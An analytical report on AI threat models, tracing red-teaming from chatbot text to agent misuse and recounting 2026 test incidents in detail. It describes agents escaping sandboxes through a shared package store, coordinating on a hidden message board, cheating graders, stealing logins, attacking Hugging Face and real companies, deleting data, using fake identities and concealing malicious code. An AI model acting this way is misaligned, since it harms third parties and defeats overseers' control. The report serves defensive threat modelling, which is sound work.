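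According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew about red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six early red-teaming exercises, selected from public reports. All six tested chatbots or the language models behind them: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

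One of the exercises produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful text was easy to get, so more difficult risks may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues also quote the definition of red-teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI. Its first example of a flaw is "harmful or discriminatory outputs", listed ahead of "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which could cover an agent's actions.

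Safety filters developed around text too. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, judges whether text is unsafe. When Wan and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation tool, it flagged some refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) says this kind of evaluation assumes that a model affects the world mainly through language. That assumption is more reasonable for a chatbot than for an agent.

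*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. In later operations it increasingly looked for harmful content, though it kept testing for problems such as stolen data and leaked credentials.

Four of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues present from Microsoft's red teaming concern what a model generates: illegal content, a scammer's side of a conversation, replies to a distressed user, and images with a gender bias. The fifth is a conventional security flaw in outdated video software. None involves an agent misusing access it already had. Microsoft chose which examples to publish, so they may not be typical of its operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention an operation in which testers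 used hidden instructions to make a system write and run code that extracted private data. They advise red teams to test whole systems, because testing the model alone can miss weaknesses in the software around it.

Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that AI red-teaming "overindexes on model-specific behaviors" and neglects how models work within applications and affect the outside world. Their position paper contains no counts, but the early exercises support their argument.

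### Text is cheap to grade

AdvBench, the most reused dataset in the papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, lists 520 harmful behaviours to request from a model. A researcher can send all 520 requests and have software grade the replies. The simplest grader looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that".

Testing an agent takes more work than testing what a model says, because the agent needs something to act on. Li and colleagues report that a test with real tools in an isolated environment takes about eight hours, against 15 minutes when a language model imitates the tools. The quicker method is less reliable. When people checked the failures it found, they confirmed only 68.8% as real risks.

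Yu and colleagues say that current benchmarks rely on prompts "optimized for ease of measurement", and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes a preference for risks that are easy to measure. Both are consistent with the explanation that threat models focus on text because it is easier to measure, though neither shows that this is the cause.

Automated grading can be inaccurate. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 responses from two models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader and the model, while a human grader put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. In one example, a model asked to write fake news produces an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and labels it false. A grader that searches for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse.

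An agent's action can be easier to judge than a model's text. To test whether an agent transferred money, for example, software can check the simulated account. Most of the extra effort in testing agents probably goes into building and running a realistic environment, since many agent benchmarks can score the result automatically.

### Early models could not act

The simplest explanation is that early chatbots could do little except produce text. Bullwinkel and colleagues date the change at Microsoft to February 2023, when the company released Bing Chat and began connecting language models to tools, databases and other outside sources. Nearly all of the agent benchmarks appeared after 2023, which fits this explanation.

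The focus on text probably lasted partly because researchers reuse one another's work. Researchers used an existing list of risks in 53 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, and developed their own definition of harm in only five. Another 23 papers gave no definition. A definition written for chatbots could easily be reused in a study of agents without anyone asking whether it still made sense. Wan and colleagues did not check how often this happened.

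### Security work treated the AI as the target

Early research on AI security dealt mainly with inputs that fool a classifier and with poisoned training data, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field by researchers from security companies and research institutes. The models were small parts of larger systems, and researchers asked how an outsider could attack them.

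Red-teaming often keeps the same roles. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* says the usual threat is a malicious person or an unexpected query. Microsoft's red team describes its tests using a standard scheme in which the "Actor" is the person or people the testers imitate. The Actor can be an innocent user, so the scheme covers accidents, but the definition excludes the model itself.

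*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar criticism of three prominent agent benchmarks, AgentDojo, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, which concentrate on resistance to malicious instructions. Li and colleagues' figures show how far this applies to the other benchmarks:

| Where the pressure to cause harm comes from | Benchmarks (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Hostile material in the agent's environment | 13 |
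| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| The task or its incentives, with no explicit adversary | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

Of the eight benchmarks about tasks and incentives, three use simulated household robots and one is based on text games, so only some of them test something similar to an agent with company logins. All six benchmarks on agents' own tendencies date from 2025 or 2026.

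The habit of treating the AI as a target helps to explain why researchers were slow to test for agents that cause harm without an attacker. It does not explain why threat models have focused on text, since AgentDojo treats the agent as a target and still measures what the agent does.

### Safety and security sit in different teams

An unauthorised action by an agent can be both a security breach and a sign that training has given the model the wrong goals. If different teams handle these problems, each may see only part of what is happening.

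OpenAI provided some evidence for this in its August 2026 technical report on agents that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising such behaviour can require specialists in security, safety, alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and the later stages of training. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to stop an experiment.

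The company also admitted a gap in its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. The monitoring had focused on employees' use of models for coding, not on research workloads. One internal team saw some of the agents' unusual activity in May 2026, but its significance was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July.

This is good evidence that poor coordination can delay a response, but weaker evidence that separate teams caused the focus on text. The monitoring gap concerned which workloads OpenAI watched, and the account is one company's retrospective on one incident. Microsoft's experience also suggests that a single team is not enough to prevent the problem. Its red team tested for both security flaws and harmful content, and its work still shifted towards content.

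### The case for treating AI as the attacker

Gekker and colleagues propose reversing the usual roles in threat models, so that the AI attacks the infrastructure it runs on. They mainly have in mind an agent directed by an attacker, such as a dishonest employee, a criminal group, a hostile state or another AI system. The attacker might give the agent explicit orders, manipulate its tasks or exploit any goals it has that differ from its owner's. Gekker and colleagues add that most of this threat modelling would also be useful if an AI attacked without direction.

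The argument starts with the agent's position inside the network, where it may already have extensive permissions and attract little suspicion. An attacker who breaks into a network normally needs to communicate with the software they leave there, and defenders can look for that traffic. An agent might be able to choose its next steps without contacting anyone.

The attacker may not have to request an attack. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents given harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities, disabled security defences or got round controls against data leaks when they met obstacles. Instructions to be creative, handle errors and make sure the task gets done could be enough to cause this. The research comes from Irregular, a security company that employs three of the paper's authors.

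Gekker and colleagues also argue that existing defences were built for people. Security teams usually deal either with many users who have limited access or with a few trusted users who have a lot. Agents can be very numerous and also have broad access, which could overwhelm checks that depend on staff time. If a company uses teams of agents, an attacker who compromises one may be able to influence the rest. They therefore recommend doing this modelling now, while companies are still expanding their use of agents and can use the results to design their systems.

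They suggest four projects:

- A catalogue of the ways agents could attack infrastructure, including how they differ from human attackers. An agent can run thousands of probes at once, but it can't plug in a USB stick or read a password in someone's notebook.
- Separate threat models for different attackers and organisations, because a criminal group and an employee would use an agent differently.
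- Red-team exercises in controlled environments, including some in which hostile agents try to compromise legitimate ones.
- Standard tests of how easily others can manipulate an agent, and of how likely it is to attack something when it is under pressure to finish a task.

Gekker and colleagues want specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to work together on threat modelling. Without the security specialists, a threat model may be too abstract to use, and without the machine-learning specialists, it may not account for how the threat will change. In a separate proposal on managing the risks of agents, the paper calls output-focused evaluation "insufficient" and recommends that assessors also examine how an agent makes plans, chooses tools and changes its environment.

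The priorities came from interviews with senior experts and a workshop at which 14 participants scored the proposals. Seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Threat modelling of AI as an attacker ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score accounted for how much work was already under way, so the ranking suggests that the experts considered the subject neglected.

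Individual specialists wrote the detailed argument separately, and the workshop did not endorse it. Irregular, which sells red-teaming, helped to design the study. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked whether its authors' commercial interests had influenced the recommendations.

The proposal covers only part of infrastructure misuse. A company that modelled attacks on its own host systems could still overlook an agent that uses its logins to misuse a supplier's website or a customer's account.

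### How far the claim holds in 2026

The claim that AI threat models concentrate on what the model says no longer describes the published guidance well. OWASP listed tool misuse in 2025, and Gekker and colleagues' agenda treats the AI itself as the attacker. The claim also doesn't describe research on agents, where most benchmarks check actions or their results. It remains a reasonable criticism of general safety testing, which still relies heavily on prompts and graded replies.

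The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that tests of agents rarely give them a realistic opportunity to misuse infrastructure. Of Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks, 26 restrict the agent to a fixed set of tools, and only five have tool misuse as a main subject. Only five use the more realistic settings of live systems or isolated environments with real tools, and none of the six benchmarks on agents' own tendencies does so. An agent could therefore pass all six without having the chance to use a real shared service in a way its owner had not authorised.

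These figures cover research published up to March 2026, not companies' private threat models, which could be better or worse.

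## What have agents done with infrastructure that was already there?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents had acted against real companies or people during testing. These were mostly cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The agents exploited security flaws, including some that were previously unknown, but they also relied heavily on services and logins they could already reach, such as an internal package store, a public code-hosting platform and passwords left on the open internet.

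### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents began misusing infrastructure two months before they broke into Hugging Face, during work unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible. According to OpenAI, the agent tried to reach the files through the package store, an internal service that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in the store.

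Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes the next day and began adding their own. The store had become a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could read and write there without exploiting any flaw. Similarly, Hardy's compiler at Tymshare overwrote the billing records using permission that its owner had granted for something else.

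By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet, partly thanks to information on the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user logins and used them to create a repository and set up a web relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the later break-in.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store through a flaw in how it renewed logins. They then overloaded the store until it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new workloads and resumed testing on 7 July. By then, the company had missed several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

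Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. On 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks rebuilt the board and got back onto the internet through further flaws in the package store.

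The agents reasoned that Hugging Face was a likely place to find material about the test. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user logins in a public dataset, checked that they worked and shared them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed them. The first exposed secrets from Hugging Face's production (live) systems, and later ones let the agents run their own code there. Within 13 hours of running code on a single worker, a unit that processes datasets, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

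The agents went through other companies' services to reach Hugging Face. One agent took over an application that required no login, which a customer was running on a cloud platform, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. The cloud company says its own platform remained secure. Agents also used an exposed login to get into someone's account on a storage service, where they kept stolen logins and attack code.

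By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had counted four accounts, each on a different outside service, that its agents had entered with exposed logins during the incident. The agents only read data in two of them. They also used public text-sharing sites, screenshot services and similar web tools without compromising them.

#### The counts

Several organisations have published figures for the scale of the incident, and each figure measures something different. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a detailed timeline from Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, jointly studied how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives their main counts.

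| Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 | Actions by the agents that Hugging Face could recover, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |
| 41 | Hugging Face production workers on which agents ran code | OpenAI |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the message board, 7 to 13 July | METR and Redwood Research, in Greenblatt |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research, in Greenblatt |

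The true number of actions may be higher, because Hugging Face could count only those it recovered. It reconstructed them partly from logs the agents left on the hijacked cloud application.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes, environments meant to limit what they could reach. Most of the activity came from one internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5%. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, so they did not assess the extent of the security breach. Their figure of 700 covers the agents that took part, some of which may not have got into Hugging Face's systems.

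#### How the companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, from a combination of security alerts that its monitoring system had sorted with a language model. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack code, so they switched to an openly available model running on their own machines.

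Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model was involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own investigation began on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems. That same day, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines. Agents running another internal model also regained control of the package store, using keys that earlier agents had left there. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

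They also found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had put on the outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins after its own breach, which helped the companies establish they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

#### The harm, and what the agents were after

The agents obtained far more access than they appear to have used. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test. They also read some technical records of search queries. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected logins for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face had to replace logins and rebuild machines, but found no tampering with its public models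 or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but according to OpenAI's later account, most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. Their written reasoning showed that they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had solved the task, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

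Some agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack might not be allowed. One described using a leaked login against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused before running code there, then continued after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others read the board and declined to take part. Those that continued acted without authorisation, even where another agent had encouraged them.

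### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, an agent gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

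All of them happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security company whose staff co-wrote Gekker and colleagues' argument for treating AI as the attacker. Each exercise asked Claude to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected. Nobody had told the agents which systems were off limits. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they could reach real companies without breaking out of their environment.

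In the incident with four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its intended target, so it attacked the real company through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. It extracted logins and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning but kept going. Anthropic's first account did not mention any deletion of data. Its fuller assessment, published in September, adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

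Claude Mythos 5 caused harm by publishing a malicious package on a public registry from which programmers install software. It expected the fictional company's systems to install the package. It needed an email address to open a registry account, and at first it looked for a phone number so that it could get an email address. It tried several ways to raise money for the number, including looking for cryptocurrency, before finding a free email provider that didn't require a phone number.

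The package stayed online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's logins from the scanner and used them to enter a company database.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three. In the September assessment, researchers re-ran the model from points in the incident's record, and it continued the attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

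None of the three affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic looked for them, although Anthropic had reached only two of them when it published its first report.

That first search also missed a set of records from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems after it could not abandon its task. This brought the total to seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the January incident was no more severe than the others, but it has published much less about it.

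Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Software searched these for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had reason to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited Mythos 5's record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The mistaken instructions therefore explain how these agents got internet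 access better than they explain what the agents did with it.

### The attempt on an open-source project

Agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*. The runs involved seven models, all trying to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could do under conditions similar to those of a capable human attacker, who could download tools and look things up.

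Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such an action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are uncertain because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

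That effort included the most serious action, an attempt to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The agent proposed the code on a public code-hosting platform, where volunteers called maintainers decide what to accept. It researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

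The agent also used a file-transfer service to send people files and messages to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Elsewhere, it attempted prompt injection against other AI systems. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a sandbox.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

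None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment. The testers had authorised the internet connection, and anyone can open an account on a code-hosting platform. But the platform's owner had not agreed to fake identities or malicious code, and it confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

The difficulty of the task may have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

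Anthropic and AISI later agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training, or the models could be recognising that they are being tested. If they are recognising the tests, a clean result would be poor evidence of how a model will behave in a real company.

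### How much do the tests say about ordinary use?

No customers were using these agents, and all of them ran without some of the safeguards used in released products. OpenAI and AISI switched off the filters that block hacking requests, and Anthropic's tests also ran without them, because the filters would have hidden the models' full abilities.

Those safeguards seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These results are encouraging, but each company tested its own products after the event, so they don't establish how the products would behave in a customer's systems.

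The testers had also told most of the agents to attack something. An agent's attack on the wrong company during a hacking exercise is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when filing expense claims. OpenAI's training runs are more relevant to ordinary work. The agent that first tried to get through the package store was filling in a spreadsheet, and the first note on the message board was a request for a scientific file.

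In another training task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular time on it. The agent had no proper way to set the time. It searched its environment, discovered that its browser was running with administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The training system rewarded it for completing the task. These agents also lacked the safeguards of a released product, but nobody had asked them to attack anything.

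The figures can't be combined into a general rate of misuse. AISI gave every agent internet access, while the agents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs may or may not have had it. Misuse looks very rare at six affected runs out of 141,006 and fairly common at 10 out of 122, but the difference may mostly reflect how many agents had the opportunity.

The public record also depends on who has searched for incidents. Anthropic found its cases only because it reviewed old tests, and its first search missed one. In an initial scan of its own evaluations in August, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders. Other developers may have similar incidents that they have not found or disclosed.

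### An attack with people in charge

People have also used agents to attack infrastructure deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

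The operators split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude used stolen logins to move further into victims' systems, and the group relied mostly on widely available security tools instead of writing its own. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting logins that did not work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

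Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* contrasts the intrusion with earlier attacks in which AI wrote code or phishing emails or automated individual tasks. But AI had already done much more than that in the 2025 campaign. A clearer difference is that people chose the targets of that campaign, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could not see this difference from its own systems. It reported the break-in to law enforcement, and in its first disclosure it wrote that the attacker might have been using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Four days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agents came from an OpenAI test.

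## Which assumptions failed, and would a better threat model have helped?

Before any of its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had considered the danger that agents might reach the outside world. It lists unauthorised outbound connections, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of a model's network activity among the risks its controls addressed. But those controls depended on several wrong assumptions about what agents could reach and how they would behave. Some of these assumptions also failed at Anthropic and AISI.

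### No direct internet access

OpenAI had set up its package store partly for security, so that agents' sandboxes would not contact public registries directly. But the store could reach the internet, so an agent that found a way to misuse it had transitive access to the internet, meaning access gained through another system.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls stopped it, but the block covered only direct connections. The agent then got out by exploiting weaknesses in the package store.

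Fixing individual flaws helped only briefly. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents were back on the internet within two days.

Agents could change the network's boundary. On 19 July, they used stolen logins to create load balancers (which distribute incoming traffic) in OpenAI's public cloud environment. This potentially exposed some internal research systems to the internet.

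A data-flow diagram could have revealed the main gap if it had shown an arrow from the package store to the outside world and somebody had asked what an agent could send along it. The same question applies to the expenses assistant, which may have no web browser but has a mail server that can send messages anywhere. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those workloads share.

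### Separate runs

The package store connected agents meant to work alone through more than a shared login. Greenblatt and the other investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the store did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice others fetching packages before any of them tried to communicate.

Removing the shared login in early July did not keep the agents apart. They built a new message board using only the permissions needed to install packages. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

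Training also connected the runs, because OpenAI had trained the model behind the new board during the weeks when agents could use the earlier board and get onto the internet. In rare cases, training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Deleting the old messages could not remove what the model had learned from them.

A threat model that considers one agent at a time will underestimate what a group can do. According to Greenblatt and the other investigators, some agents risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments because the results would help the others. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, advises companies with many agents to treat communication between agents as a permission to control and monitor. Shared folders, databases and message queues can become communication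 channels that nobody planned.

### Simulated tests

The instructions given to Anthropic's agents said they were in an offline simulation, but didn't enforce that isolation. A threat model can contain the same mistake if a team lists "the test environment is isolated" as an assumption and nobody checks the network.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argues in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that when a test's safety depends entirely on its environment staying secure, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model".

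A sandbox can also leak information to an agent without letting it out. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research. An agent could use such details to work out what other systems are nearby.

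### Impossible tasks

When people cannot do a task, they usually say so or give up. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym, and nearly all the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved.

A task that has never been solved may still be possible, but the investigators found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible one. The flaw they had to exploit could not give them the access they needed. ExploitGym contained such tasks by accident, because it can be difficult to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

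The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning allowances than its customers get, to measure the models' full abilities. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate.

Training had made this behaviour more likely. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of this kind increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

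Agents will keep being given tasks they cannot finish legitimately. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure every problem has a legitimate solution. Ordinary companies will have the same difficulty, since receipts go missing and approvers go on holiday. A team could therefore list "the agent cannot finish the task properly" as a precondition for misuse, just as it lists a fraudulent email.

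### Human speed and cost

Many security judgements assume that an attacker has limited time, money and patience. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence against this assumption. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted way in.

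The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
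|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models devised and tested their own techniques, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

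The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
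- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

The router is also another example of a test environment that differed from its description, even after five months' work and an outside review.

The network was also small and entirely on company premises, with no real users, cloud login services or leftover old systems, which could have made the attack easier or harder than in real life. A real company's old systems and careless users, for example, might give an attacker more openings. AISI told the models to attack, so the result measures ability and is little evidence of how often an agent would attack unprompted.

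Even with these caveats, $168 is less than a day's pay for a skilled security tester, and this affects how teams rank threats. Under the scoring system at Britain's Government Digital Service, a threat with a reward of 5 and a difficulty of 4 scores 1. If a cheap agent reduces the difficulty to 1, the score rises to 4, and the threat may move from near the bottom of the list to the top.

Real intrusions suggest the same change. Lorica cites one in which attackers used AI to do work in under ten hours that investigators estimated would take people about two weeks. At Hugging Face, most of the agents' recorded actions achieved nothing, but failed attempts took so little effort that the agents could keep going. An agent can therefore try everything it can reach, so an obscure internal address is poor protection.

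### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw evidence against some of these assumptions well before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The board's significance was still not apparent in early July to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents |
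| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, removed the shared login and blocked the known weaknesses |
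| 7 July | The rebuilt store was running | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |

On 27 June, responders received an alert and correctly identified what the agents were doing. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July its incident leaders did not know that the message board existed. The information had not reached the people who decided whether testing could resume.

OpenAI began shutting ExploitGym down on 19 July, 22 days after responders first linked the test to the misuse. That day, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Lorica recommends that security teams measure the time from detection to containment and decide in advance which steps staff may take without further approval.

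### The threat model or the response?

Until late May, the threat model was probably the main problem. OpenAI's controls did not account for the possibility that agents could get out through a shared service or work together across separate runs. OpenAI has described the controls but not the full analysis behind them, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had considered these possibilities and accepted the risk.

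From late May, and especially from 27 June, the evidence points more to a failure to act. The responders had already discovered anything they could have learned from a longer list of threats. They needed a rule for how to respond, such as stopping any test in which agents leave their assigned environment. That rule belongs in a threat model as an answer to Shostack's question "What are we going to do about it?"

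In early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found but did not address the possibility that the same agents would look for others. Its new design assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. This is a useful change because a team can plan for a takeover of the package store even if nobody yet knows of the flaw that would allow it.

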